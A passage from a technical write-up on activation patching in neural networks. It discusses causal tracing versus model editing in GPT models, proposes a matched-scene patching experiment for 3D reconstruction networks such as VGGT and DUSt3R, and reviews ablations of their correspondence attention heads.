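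Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the order of the names in the residual stream, where patching gave the intended answer 70% of the time, but they barely found it in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream first, which is sound advice on either view because every update to a token passes through it.

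### Finding a location and choosing where to edit

If patching shows where a network stores a fact, that seems the obvious place to edit it. Meng and colleagues applied this reasoning to their causal tracing results and developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the output weights of one MLP layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact and layer, the study compared the tracing score with how much an edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer.

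At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME's scores were so high that they left little variation between facts for tracing to predict. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

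The clearest positive relationship came from a task that closely copied tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing success shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to one layer can outweigh information that the others supply. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to other kinds of knowledge.

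The subspace illusion is a more specific explanation. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening along a single direction in the MLP's hidden values. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

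When repairing a network, trying the edit at several layers is more reliable than choosing one layer by its patching score, because a layer with a high score isn't necessarily the best one to edit. Even if an edit works, the fault may have been elsewhere.

### A checklist

- Run both directions, and investigate any component whose two scores differ widely.
- Patch groups as well as single components, and compare each group's effect with the sum of its members' effects. Include components that seem unimportant alone but could act as backups.
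- Patch in activations from an unrelated input as a control. If they change the output as much as the matched activations do, the effect probably comes from disrupting the network and not from the property under study.
- Test the chosen components and fitted directions on held-out pairs.

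## How to design a patching experiment for a 3D network

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have swapped activations between matched scenes in a depth estimator or a reconstruction network. Researchers have switched off or disturbed parts of such networks, and have swapped activations between mirrored images in vision-language models. The experiment proposed here would swap activations between matched scenes of a ball hanging in a room. All of its network outputs are invented.

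### The nearest published experiments

Sanghavi swapped depth information within 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, using an image classifier rather than a 3D network. The swap replaced only the component of each token along a linear depth probe's direction, and Sanghavi then applied the probes of later layers to measure how much of the effect remained. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12, while a swap at layer 1 kept only 12% at layer 2. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer.

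Each layer has its own probe, so a simpler possibility is that the probes at layers 1 and 2 read different directions. The second probe would then miss most of the change even if the residual stream carried it forward unchanged. The classifier also has no depth output, so the experiment can't show whether the network uses depth for anything.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used matched images and measured the network's own answer. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, then swapped tokens between an image with two objects and a copy with one object removed. In early layers, inserting the missing object's token changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In middle layers, swapping the other object's token also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object looks the same in both images, so attention must have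 brought the difference into its token.

The transfer was incomplete with more objects. When the clean image had three objects and the corrupted image had one, swapping the shared object's token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. In the final layers, linear probes on object tokens predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer.

The ball experiment also relies on tokens that start out identical and come to differ only through attention, but the difference comes from a second photograph instead of a second object.

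### One ball at two distances

In the clean scene, a ball of radius 0.2 metres hangs with its nearest point 2 metres from the first camera. In the corrupted scene, the ball has a radius of 0.4 metres and its nearest point is 4 metres away. Because its radius and distance both double, the ball covers exactly the same pixels in view 1. The wall behind is 6 metres away in both scenes.

The second camera is 0.2 metres to the right and faces the same way. With a focal length of 500 pixels, the shifts between the two views (the *disparities*) are

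- near ball: 500 × 0.2 / 2 = 50 pixels
- far ball: 500 × 0.2 / 4 = 25 pixels
- wall: 500 × 0.2 / 6 = 16.7 pixels

Only view 2 distinguishes the scenes, provided that nothing else in view 1 reveals the ball's distance, as shadows could. Bratulić and colleagues arranged identical objects in a circle and found that VGGT worked when uneven lighting cast distinctive shadows, but failed when the lighting was symmetrical too. The renderer should therefore leave out the ball's shadow and reflections, light the room from very far away so that the shading doesn't depend on distance, and enlarge the ball's texture along with the ball. It is safest to render view 1 once and use the same file in both runs.

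DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 first encode each image separately, so if only view 2 is corrupted, view 1's tokens are identical in the clean and corrupted runs when they leave the encoder. If replacing view 1's tokens with those from the other run later in the network changes the output, the difference between the two sets of tokens must have come from view 2 through cross-view attention.

Besides the ball and the wall, the room should have a textured floor, side walls and some furniture to make the camera's movement clearer. A small turn of the camera shifts a distant flat wall in much the same way as a step to the side, so with only the ball and the wall, a network could attribute the ball's different shift to a different camera movement. The room should also include a post 3 metres away, well to the side of the ball, as a control.

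Existing tools cover most of this. Bratulić and colleagues rendered objects in Blender with known depth, camera positions and correspondences, and one of their camera layouts is the same parallel pair. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) provides 2,832 variants of simulated scenes, each made by deleting, moving or rescaling one object or changing its mass. The ball needs two of these changes at once, a move and a rescaling by the same factor.

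### The measurement and the expected pattern

The output measure is the ball's predicted depth in view 1 divided by the wall's. Suppose a network gives these results:

| | Clean run | Corrupted run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball depth / wall depth | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| Post depth / wall depth | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498 |

The recovery score for the ball is

(0.417 − 0.667) / (0.333 − 0.667) = 0.75

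The hypothesis is that cross-view attention brings the ball's depth into view 1's tokens on the ball well before the last layer, and that later layers use it. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on both scenes and check that the ratios are close to 0.333 and 0.667.
2. In the corrupted run, replace all of view 1's tokens after one layer with their clean values. Repeat for every layer, then do the same for view 2.
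3. In the layers where view 1's score rises, replace smaller groups: the tokens inside the ball, those on its outline, the wall, the camera and register tokens, and the rest.
4. Insert corrupted tokens into the clean run in the same way.
5. Repeat everything in new rooms, with other textures and ball positions.

Step 1 matters because the network may estimate depth from view 1 alone. Gaubil and colleagues found that DUSt3R's encoder already yields a good estimate of view 1's geometry. If the network predicts that the ball is at half the wall's distance in both scenes, there is no gap for patching to recover.

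The network's design determines the scores at both ends of each curve in step 2, so you can use them to check the code. At the encoder's output, replacing view 2 must give a score of 1, because view 2 is the only difference between the runs, and replacing view 1 must give 0. After the last layer, replacing view 1 should give 1 and replacing view 2 should give 0, because the output head computes view 1's depth from view 1's tokens. The results to report are where the curves cross between these ends and whether the rise in view 1's curve comes from the ball's own tokens.

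### Objects that move between tokens

In view 2, the near ball is 25 pixels farther left in the clean run than in the corrupted run, or about 1.8 image patches of 14 pixels. Replacing view 2's tokens in place would therefore overwrite some wall tokens with ball tokens, and vice versa. The ball also shifts by 50 pixels, or about 3.6 patches, between the views, but this doesn't affect patching directly because each replacement stays within one view.

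Patching only view 1 avoids the problem, but it can't show how view 2 represents the ball. Another remedy is to line the objects up with the grid of image patches, as Huang and Chang did. If the cameras are 0.224 metres apart instead of 0.2, the shifts become 56 and 28 pixels, or exactly four and two patches. The ball's tokens from the clean run then fit into the corrupted run two columns to the right. The fit is exact only for the nearest point of the ball, and is about 2 pixels off at the outline, which is slightly farther away.

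A moved token also carries information about its old position. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) compared corresponding tokens from two views in VGGT when they were one to three positions apart. Their similarity was lowest around layers 6 to 10, then rose until they were almost identical in the final layers. Moving tokens is therefore riskiest around layers 6 to 10. Later layers look safer, although a small remaining difference could affect the predicted depth.

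A cruder method needs no realignment. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) swapped activations between charts at the rows and columns covering the dots in either image. For the ball, this means replacing a block wide enough to contain both positions. The block also includes a strip of wall, so the result is harder to attribute to the ball.

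The last option is to change the distance between the cameras. If the near ball's cameras are only 0.1 metres apart, its shift is 500 × 0.1 / 2 = 25 pixels, the same as the far ball's. In both views, the ball now looks the same and occupies the same place as in the far-ball run, while the wall shifts by 8.3 pixels instead of 16.7. The drawback is that the background and the camera movement differ between the runs. But this pair can be used to test whether view 1's tokens hold the ball's depth relative to the room or only its shift in the image, which the original pair can't.

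Tokens on the ball's outline contain both ball and wall. In a similar situation, Zou and Marttinen chose each object's tokens by their overlap with its mask and made no net change to tokens shared by two objects. The ball is about 91 pixels across, or 6.5 image patches, so enough tokens contain only ball.

### One number from a whole depth map

The ball covers only 2.4% of the 518 by 518 pixel depth map, so the average error over the whole map would mostly measure the walls and floor. A better measure is the median depth over a small square at the centre of the ball, divided by the median depth over the wall. The same pixels work in every run because view 1 doesn't change.

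The measure should also show the direction of the change. To test which layers matter, *RegimeVGGT* divides the size of the change in a head's output by the size of the clean output. This ratio shows how far the output moved, but not whether the ball came closer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* uses the squared error between the robot movements the network predicts and the target ones. That error falls whenever the prediction gets closer to the target, even if the improvement has nothing to do with the swapped property.

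A score for a continuous quantity depends on its units. The patched output of 0.417 gives a recovery of 0.75 with depth ratios, 0.68 with the logarithms of the same three ratios, and 0.60 with their reciprocals. None of these is wrong, but the experimenter should choose one before seeing the results and use it throughout.

A single number leaves out the rest of the map, so it helps to check in each patched run whether the ball still has a round surface or has become a flat disc or a blur, and whether the post has moved. A broken network could easily place the ball at half the wall's distance, which would give a recovery of 0.50 without restoring anything.

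Using several donor scenes makes the test more demanding. A ball whose radius is a tenth of its distance looks the same in view 1 at 2, 2.5, 3 or 4 metres, but the correct ratios for these depths are 0.333, 0.417, 0.5 and 0.667. The patched output should follow the depth in the scene that supplied the tokens. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies this standard to swaps of internal states in transformers that reuse the same layers. A swap should produce the result that belongs to the inserted state, not just make the network worse.

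### Scale and reference frame

Many networks recover a scene only up to an unknown scale, so a change in the ball's depth in metres may reflect a change in the scale of the whole scene rather than in the ball's position. *MapAnything* (2025) describes a reconstruction network that predicts depth without absolute scale and computes one scaling factor for the scene from a separate token. Patching that token would rescale the depths of the ball, the post and the wall by the same factor.

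A single scale correction for all scenes isn't enough. *Frame-Consistent Feed-Forward 3D Gaussian Splatting from Sparse Unposed Images* (2026) compared the scale of camera positions from a pose-estimation network with the scale from the kind of pipeline that supplied a reconstruction network's training poses. The ratio between the two scales varied from scene to scene, with a standard deviation of 43% of the mean on one dataset and 22% on another.

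Dividing each run's depths by the wall's depth in that run removes the run's scale. The result also matches the images, where the wall's shift divided by the ball's shift gives the same ratios, 16.7/50 = 0.333 and 16.7/25 = 0.667.

However, the ratio can't distinguish a nearer ball from a farther wall. It is 0.417 for a ball at 2.5 metres in front of a wall at 6, and also for a ball at 4 metres in front of a wall at 9.6. The post-to-wall ratio can separate these cases. If the post is still at 3 metres, that ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.31 when the wall moves from 6 metres to 9.6.

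The reference frame doesn't complicate depth in view 1, because the first camera is the same in every run. It matters for points from view 2 and for networks without a reference view, such as π³, a successor to VGGT. According to *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025), π³'s training uses relative poses between all images rather than coordinates tied to the first.

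The usual remedy is to align the two reconstructions with one scale, one rotation and one translation. The work on frame-consistent splatting fits these to the camera centres, but with only two cameras the reconstruction can still rotate freely about the line between them. Fitting to points on the walls and furniture avoids this. The fit needs to exclude the ball, or the alignment could absorb some of the effect under study.

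The images should also stay in the same order across runs. VGGT gives the first image its own camera and register tokens, so swapping the two photographs changes more than the coordinate frame. Repeating the experiment with the order reversed in both runs is a useful extra test.

### The same depth in both views

Suppose we patch the clean tokens into view 1 after layer 12. View 2's tokens still come from the scene with the far ball, and every later cross-view layer can copy that information back into view 1. A low score could then mean either that view 1's tokens didn't hold the depth at layer 12 or that they did and later layers overwrote it.

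Patching the ball's tokens in view 1, in view 2 and in both together helps to separate these explanations. If the scores were 0.30, 0.35 and 0.95, patching both views would restore far more than the sum of their separate effects, which is a sign of interaction. This test requires three sweeps instead of one, as well as realigning view 2.

Another remedy is to keep replacing view 1's tokens over several layers, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* does in some of its experiments. But the replacement has to stop early enough that the remaining layers still have something to compute, because continuing it to the last layer only copies the clean output.

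Depth may also be spread over many tokens within a view. *RegimeVGGT* suggests this is one reason why disturbing a single layer affects VGGT's depth output less than its camera output, which depends on one token per image. If so, patching any single token on the ball could have almost no effect, even though patching them all together has a large one. The experiment should therefore patch groups of tokens before single tokens.

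A drawback of larger swaps is that a whole token carries texture, position and other properties as well as depth, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* warns. In the ball pair, view 1 is the same in both runs, so these properties mostly cancel. The swap still transfers everything that view 2 contributed, which could include the network's confidence or its estimate of the camera movement as well as the ball's depth. Swapping only the component along a linear probe's depth direction would narrow the swap, but the network might not use that direction.

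### Output heads that read several layers

In many networks, the output head takes input from several layers. *Scal3R* (2026) describes a VGGT-style network whose depth and point heads use layers 4, 11, 17 and 24. (Code often counts layers from 0, so it is worth checking the numbers in the model file.)

If the clean tokens go into view 1 after layer 20, the head still receives layer 17's tokens from the corrupted run, and these may already place the ball at 4 metres. The score would then be low even if layer 20 contained everything needed for the right answer. A patch after layer 14 has less of this problem because it changes the tokens the head receives from layer 17. A plot of scores by layer could therefore peak in the middle just because of how the head is connected.

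To measure how much information bypasses each layer, the experimenter runs three patches: one replaces the tokens in the stream, one replaces only what the head receives from earlier layers, and one replaces both. If these give 0.40, 0.45 and 0.95 at layer 20, a good part of the depth information reaches the head without passing through that layer. This triples the number of runs, and the combined patch has limited value in late layers, where it gives the head nearly all of its clean input.

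A network whose head reads only the last layer, such as the DUSt3R checkpoint with a linear head, avoids the bypass. Results from that checkpoint may not carry over to VGGT, because the type of head affects how quickly the reconstruction improves from layer to layer.

### Rendered scenes unlike the training data

A network may process an image of a shadowless ball hanging in a room differently from an ordinary photograph. Gaubil and colleagues provide some evidence that the kind of scene matters. In DUSt3R, the best cross-view attention head matched 90% of image patches correctly in rooms rendered from scans of real buildings, but 70% and 55% on two sets of single objects in computer-generated rooms. In VGGT the pattern was reversed, with 38% in the scanned rooms and 59% and 47% on the objects.

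The first remedy is to use only scenes where both unpatched outputs are close to the truth. This takes little work, but it selects scenes that are easy for the network. The second is to vary the scenes. Gaubil and colleagues already render objects in rooms with random textures, materials and lighting, also with a focal length of 500 pixels, and a similar set-up could produce hundreds of ball pairs. Placing the ball in scanned rooms would make the pictures more realistic.

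Making the scenes more realistic eventually conflicts with keeping view 1 identical in both. *SceneForge* (2026) edits 3D scenes and renders the result from several cameras, with the lighting updated to match. The ball's shadow would then differ between the scenes, which would change view 1. Photographs of two real balls on strings would have the same problem. Such pairs are still useful for checking whether a result holds up, but recovery from view 1's tokens would no longer prove that the information came from view 2.

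### Compute

An image of 518 × 518 pixels has 37 × 37 = 1,369 image patches. Replacing the activation at each patch separately after each of 24 layers takes 32,856 runs per view for one pair of scenes. For VGGT, this means one replacement after each pair of within-view and cross-view layers. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) uses one second per run as an illustrative running time. At that rate, the sweep takes about nine hours per view, or 38 days for one view in each of 100 pairs.

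Coarser sweeps take far less time. Replacing all of one view's tokens takes 24 runs for each pair, so testing both views on 100 pairs takes 80 minutes. Replacing five groups of tokens in view 1, one group at a time, takes another 3.3 hours. However, a group's score doesn't show which of its tokens matter.

The single-token sweep can then focus on the ball and a few layers. The ball has the area of about 33 image patches, so patching it in eight layers takes about 264 runs, or less than five minutes per pair. Knockouts and similar tests give a rough idea of which layers to start with. *RegimeVGGT* found the largest effects in layers 11 to 18, and Zhang and colleagues could remove many early layers and some late ones with little loss of accuracy. These tests measured accuracy over whole scenes, however, so the coarse sweep should still include every layer.

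The encoder needs to run only once per image, and each patched run can start from stored activations at the patched layer. Both shortcuts save compute without reducing accuracy.

### Single images, surface normals and object identity

A single-image depth estimator can't use the ball pair, because the two input images would be identical. The scenes have to differ in something visible, such as where the ball's shadow falls on the floor. As long as the ball's own pixels and the rest of the room stay the same, any difference in the ball's tokens must come from the shadow, through attention within the image.

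For surface normals, a flat panel 3 metres away replaces the ball. It faces the camera in one scene and is turned 30° about a vertical axis in the other, with its outline and texture stretched so that view 1 is unchanged. The panel's brightness and the depth at its centre must be the same in both scenes. Brightness normally depends on tilt, so the panel should emit its own light. With the cameras 0.2 metres apart, turning the panel shifts points near its left and right edges, half a metre from the centre, by only about 3 pixels in opposite directions in view 2. Placing the cameras 0.6 metres apart triples the shift.

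VGGT doesn't output normals, but fitting a plane to the panel's predicted points gives one. Recovery is measured as the normal's rotation about the vertical axis, so tilt in other directions doesn't count. Swapping tokens between two panels that both face the camera, but at different distances, is a useful control. If that swap also changes the estimated tilt, the patch isn't specific to the normal.

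Object identity is harder to test, because a reconstruction network doesn't output object labels. One option is to hang two identical balls side by side and place the second camera in front of them in one scene and the same distance behind them in the other. The balls look the same in view 2 either way, but the left-hand one is a different ball in each scene, and only the surroundings show which. The material, size, distance and lighting of the balls must stay fixed. The experiment measures where the network places view 2's left-hand ball in the first camera's coordinates, on a scale from −1 at one ball's position to 1 at the other's. The network may well fail to reconstruct the view from behind, which would leave nothing to patch.

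Object category is simpler to study in a vision-language model. The experimenter can replace a football with a melon that has the same outline, position and lighting, then measure the logit difference between the two names.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

For the ball in two views, several outcomes would contradict the claim that view 1's tokens on the ball receive its depth and that later layers use it:

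- The clean and corrupted ratios are nearly the same. The network then isn't using view 2 to place the ball, and probably relies on what such scenes usually look like.
- In the middle layers, the ball's tokens score near zero while the camera and register tokens, or tokens elsewhere in view 1, score high. The depth would then reach the ball's tokens only late, by way of other tokens.
- Donor scenes with the ball at 2, 2.5 and 3 metres all produce the same patched output.
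- The post moves relative to the wall about as much as the ball does, so the patch changes the whole scene.
- Tokens from an unrelated room, where the ball is also at 4 metres, change the ratio as much as the matched tokens do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends this kind of control.
- The effect disappears in new rooms, or when a cube replaces the ball.

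In the pair with different camera distances, the ball shifts by 25 pixels in both scenes, because the near ball is seen by cameras 0.1 metres apart and the far ball by cameras 0.2 metres apart. If swapping view 1's ball tokens between these scenes has no effect, even though the same swap in the original pair gave a recovery of 0.75, the tokens probably hold the ball's shift in the image, or its depth in units of the camera movement. A later layer would still have to combine either one with information about the wall.

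Even with a recovery of 1, we would not know how the network compares the photographs. It could match the ball's surface across the views or use which part of the wallpaper the ball hides in view 2. Repeating the experiment with a plain stretch of wall behind the ball would remove the second cue.

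## What interventions inside reconstruction networks have shown

Most interventions inside reconstruction networks remove or disrupt a component. Researchers have zeroed attention weights, blended them with uniform ones, shuffled them, and skipped whole layers. These tests can show that a network depends on a component, but not what information the component carries. Swapping activations between matched runs on two scenes could show this, because it brings information from one scene into the network's processing of the other.

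### Heads that match points

Much of this work concerns *correspondence heads*, the attention heads that match points between photographs. Bratulić and colleagues found them by measuring how often each head's attention from a patch in one photograph was strongest at the true matching patch in the other. The most accurate heads in VGGT are in layers 10 to 16, and Depth Anything 3 also has correspondence heads in its middle layers. In DUSt3R, they start in the first decoder block and match better from the second view to the first than in the other direction, probably because the two decoders have separate weights.

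Matches in VGGT's early layers tend to be semantic, so a chair leg in one photograph may match the wrong chair leg in the other. Gaubil and colleagues saw a similar pattern in DUSt3R, where early blocks match patches that look alike and later blocks match patches that show the same 3D point. The best attention head's matching accuracy rises from 40% at the start of the decoder to nearly 90% after six blocks.

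Matches in later layers can distinguish identical objects. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* shows two photographs of a scene with two identical candles. VGGT's attention at layer 15 links each candle to itself in the other photograph. This is a single example, and the candles' surroundings may have helped distinguish them.

Other heads in the same layers behave differently. In DUSt3R's first block, Gaubil and colleagues identified five heads that attend to candidate matches, two that attend to the top-left token regardless of the query, and two that seem to search along rows or columns.

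### Switching off the matching heads

Bratulić and colleagues then zeroed attention weights in the heads that matched best, at four levels of locality. Suppose a head in VGGT, for a patch on the front of the cardboard box, puts 0.60 of its attention on the true match in the other photograph, 0.25 on the patches around the match, 0.05 on the rest of that photograph and 0.10 on its own photograph. These numbers are invented:

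| Level | Weights set to zero | Attention left |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | the true match | 0.40 |
| Block | a 5 × 5 block around the match | 0.15 |
| Image map | the whole of the other photograph | 0.10 |
| Whole head | everything | 0 |

Bratulić and colleagues ran the test on rendered objects from five categories. They measured the damage by computing the fundamental matrix from the network's predicted camera poses and comparing its Sampson error with the intact network's. As controls, they zeroed attention in randomly chosen early and late layers.

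In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, knocking out the matching heads in the middle layers raised the error so much that Bratulić and colleagues considered it a complete failure. The controls had no significant effect. In VGGT, knocking out four heads in a single layer, or fewer heads per layer across several layers, was enough to cause severe damage. In DUSt3R, early layers mattered too, as expected from where its matching heads are.

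Removing only the exact matches did less damage. In the example, 25% of the attention still falls on patches beside the true match, which is enough to locate the point to within a patch or two. Under the two broadest interventions, DUSt3R gave no valid camera pose in 72% of cases. The errors reported for those interventions come from the remaining cases, which were probably the least damaged, so these errors likely understate the effect.

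Bratulić and colleagues caution that the heads may have functions other than matching, and that disrupting those functions could account for some of the damage. The narrower interventions reduce this concern because they leave most of a head's other attention in place.

The control heads differ from the matching heads in layer as well as in matching accuracy, and VGGT's middle layers are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. A better control would disable four heads that match poorly but are in the same layer as the matching heads. If that did little harm, the damage from disabling the matching heads would be due to those heads and not just to their layer.

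The Sampson error also depends only on the cameras, so the experiment doesn't test depth. Because the error is measured on the final output, it doesn't show at which later layer the camera information is lost. Running the fundamental-matrix probes again on the damaged network would show that.

### Blending in uniform attention

Gaubil and colleagues used a gentler intervention on DUSt3R. They blended the attention weights of one layer with uniform weights:

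new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α / n

Here *n* is the number of tokens the layer can attend to. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one of 1,000 patches, a strength α of 0.05 lowers that weight only to 0.855. At α = 1, the weight becomes 0.001, and every token receives the same average of all the values.

These are the increases in consistency error, the disagreement between the two views' predictions:

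| Strength α | Cross-view layers, mean | Single-view layers, mean | Worst cross-view layer | Worst single-view layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 28.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 1.4% | 75.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 31.2% | 6.5% | 227.2% | 35.4% |
| 0.50 | 75.9% | 19.8% | 463.3% | 92.1% |
| 1.00 | 448.4% | 68.3% | 3,497.7% | 264.0% |

According to the study's text, disturbing cross-view layers has an effect 5.03 to 13.25 times larger on average. But those ratios match the worst layers, and the ratios of the means are about 3.8 to 7.8.

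The mean error increase for cross-view layers depends heavily on one layer. At full strength, intervening on the cross-view layer in the first of DUSt3R's 12 decoder blocks raises the error most, by 3,498%. The mean across all 12 cross-view layers is 448%, so this layer accounts for about 65% of the total increase. The other eleven raise the error by an average of 171%. Leaving out the worst single-view layer gives a single-view average of 51%, so the cross-view average is still about 3.4 times as large.

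These results support the claim that consistency between views depends on selective cross-view attention. They don't test the other half of Gaubil and colleagues' account, in which single-view attention corrects the shape of the second view. Testing this would require the same experiment to measure the aligned error, which ignores the second view's position and orientation. If the account is right, intervening on single-view layers should increase that error at least as much as intervening on cross-view layers.

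Unlike a swap, blending at full strength makes the layer pass on an average over the whole of the other photograph, which the network would rarely if ever receive in normal use. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the matches.

### Removing or scrambling whole layers

VGGT's cross-view attention (usually called global attention, since it covers all tokens of all images) becomes very slow with hundreds of photographs. Several groups have therefore looked for layers that don't need it, and their tests also serve as ablations.

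The block-sparse attention study skipped global attention layers in VGGT without retraining. It measured pose with AUC@30, which averages accuracy over error tolerances up to 30°. The intact network scores about 0.91 on CO3Dv2. Skipping four layers in the middle of the 24 reduced the score to zero. Skipping the first four did little harm, and skipping the last four caused a moderate drop on CO3Dv2 and smaller losses on three other datasets.

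*RegimeVGGT* scrambles a layer instead of skipping it, by shuffling the keys of all image patches across all photographs while leaving the queries and values unchanged. A token that would have copied information from its true match now copies from a random patch. The attention remains as sharp as before, unlike in the blending experiment. Shuffling had the largest effect around layer 15 for the camera output and layer 14 for depth, and no measurable effect in the first ten layers.

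This test would miss any contribution the early layers make through nearly uniform attention. Each token then receives roughly the average of all the values, and shuffling the keys doesn't change an average. *AVGGT*, another speed-up study, describes early attention similarly. Turning all the photographs upside down almost completely changed the strongest attention links in layer 4, while those in layer 11 mostly stayed on the same parts of the scene. In π³, restricting the first ten global layers to attention within each photograph lowered AUC@30 only from 89.5 to 89.3 out of 100.

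Sung, Kim and Lim (2026) argue in *GPA-VGGT* that VGGT's early layers still need some information from the other photographs. When they restricted these layers to attention within each photograph, the activations after block 8 moved by 15.5% of their normal spread. Giving the layers a small shared set of tokens, consisting of the camera and register tokens and averaged summaries of image patches, halved the shift to 7.8%. The shifts also pointed in different directions for different photographs, with an average cosine similarity of −0.09. Such shifts could disturb the cameras' relative positions, whereas a shift common to all the photographs might not.

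The usual pose score, AUC@30, can fail to reflect this kind of damage. On CO3D, AVGGT's milder setting scored 90.7 on AUC@30, compared with 91.7 for VGGT, but 51.9 compared with 57.5 on AUC@3, which only counts errors up to 3°. On RealEstate10K, the two were nearly equal even on AUC@3. AVGGT also discards keys in later layers, so the loss on CO3D isn't necessarily due to the early ones.

Removing one layer at a time can hide the importance of the last layers. In *RegimeVGGT*, scrambling any single layer from 19 to 24 had little effect, but skipping global attention in all six ruined the camera poses while leaving the dense reconstruction intact. Several late layers can probably each supply the camera tokens with the necessary information, so losing one matters little. This would also explain why *AVGGT* could restrict attention in the last four layers to single photographs with only a slight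 drop in performance, since layers 19 and 20 still had global attention.

Other networks depend on different layers. In MapAnything, skipping the first nine of twelve global layers did no more harm than skipping only the last one. The block-sparse attention study suggests this is because MapAnything has no camera tokens and predicts poses from image tokens. But π³ has no camera tokens either, and the same study found that it behaves much like VGGT. π³ may resemble VGGT because its training started from VGGT's weights.

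Removing a component from a trained network tests whether that network's weights depend on it, but can't establish whether the task requires it, because a network trained without the component may learn to manage without it. For example, Wang and colleagues trained VGGT-Ω with some global layers restricted to its scene tokens, and the network learned to send information through those tokens.

*RegimeVGGT* also ablates individual image patches. It predicts each patch's depth from its position, colour and edge strength, then picks the 10% of patches where this prediction is worst. These lie mostly along depth edges and object outlines. Ablating them changed the depth output 2.1 times as much as ablating random patches, though the difference was smaller in flat scenes. These patches may hold information that the network can't get elsewhere. Alternatively, their depths may be unusual, so the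 output changes more when the network predicts a typical depth instead. Comparing them with easily predicted patches of equally unusual depth would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Whether matching is enough

The knockouts suggest that VGGT, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3 need their matching heads. Gaubil and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to show that matching is also sufficient. In DUSt3R, they replaced the matching heads' attention maps with the true correspondences, for every patch that had one. Doing this in either view's decoder alone made no significant difference, and doing it in both slightly worsened the reconstruction.

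This is only weak evidence against matching. Perfect matches didn't help, but DUSt3R's best heads were already right about 90% of the time on these scenes, which left little to gain. The experiment also counted any head with an accuracy above 2% as a matching head. Many of these heads must mostly attend to something else, and the replacement removed that as well. The loss was small considering how much was overwritten, which suggests that the true matches can replace most of what these heads normally attend to.

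A more informative version would use only the most accurate heads, on pairs of photographs that DUSt3R reconstructs badly. If correct matches repaired the reconstruction, poor matching caused the failure. If they didn't, the cause is probably how later layers use the matches, or a lack of information that the matches don't supply.

The block-sparse attention study provides indirect evidence. It kept only the groups of image patches with the strongest estimated attention, along with all links to the camera and register tokens. VGGT's AUC@30 on CO3Dv2 was 0.860 with about half of the attention computation skipped and 0.795 with three quarters skipped. Removing four middle layers harmed the network far more. Most of the network's performance therefore seems to depend on a small share of strong links, but these links come from all heads and include some that aren't matches.

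None of these experiments shows what information a matching head passes on. The value it copies from a matching patch could contain the patch's position in the photograph, its appearance, or an estimate of its depth, and each would imply a different account of how the network works out geometry. Later layers could triangulate depth if the head copies position, but if it copies a depth estimate, they may only be reconciling two estimates.

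To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could hold the attention weights fixed and replace only the values with those from a second scene where the matching patch has a different texture but the same position and depth. Other scenes would change only the patch's position or only its depth. The head supplies whichever property changes the reconstruction when replaced.

### Hidden image patches

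Bratulić and colleagues also intervened on the input. They covered parts of one image in white, hiding patches with known matches and the patches next to them, and counted how many of VGGT's 384 global attention heads still linked each hidden patch to its true match. Over 40 rendered scenes, about half of the heads that had matched a patch before still did so when it was hidden. VGGT's Sampson error rose only slightly, whereas the error rose clearly for SIFT and SuperGlue, which match image features explicitly.

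Bratulić and colleagues conclude that VGGT fills in, or hallucinates, the missing correspondences. They suggest that this ability may come from DINOv2, which was trained partly to predict masked patches. That is plausible, but the cameras were only 10° to 25° apart, so a hidden patch often has its match at a similar position in the other photograph. A head could find the match from position alone, or from the matches of the visible patches around it. Repeating the count with widely separated cameras, and comparing it with a rule that always picks the same position, would show how much VGGT fills in.

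The small rise in Sampson error is even weaker evidence, because a handful of good matches can be enough to determine two cameras' relative pose, and most of each photograph remained visible.

Bratulić and colleagues compared the network's runs on clean and covered photographs but didn't exchange activations between them. The photographs would make a good matched pair for activation patching. Restoring the clean tokens of the hidden patches after each layer in turn would show whether later layers still depend on them or whether the network has already recovered the missing information.

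### Unrelated photographs

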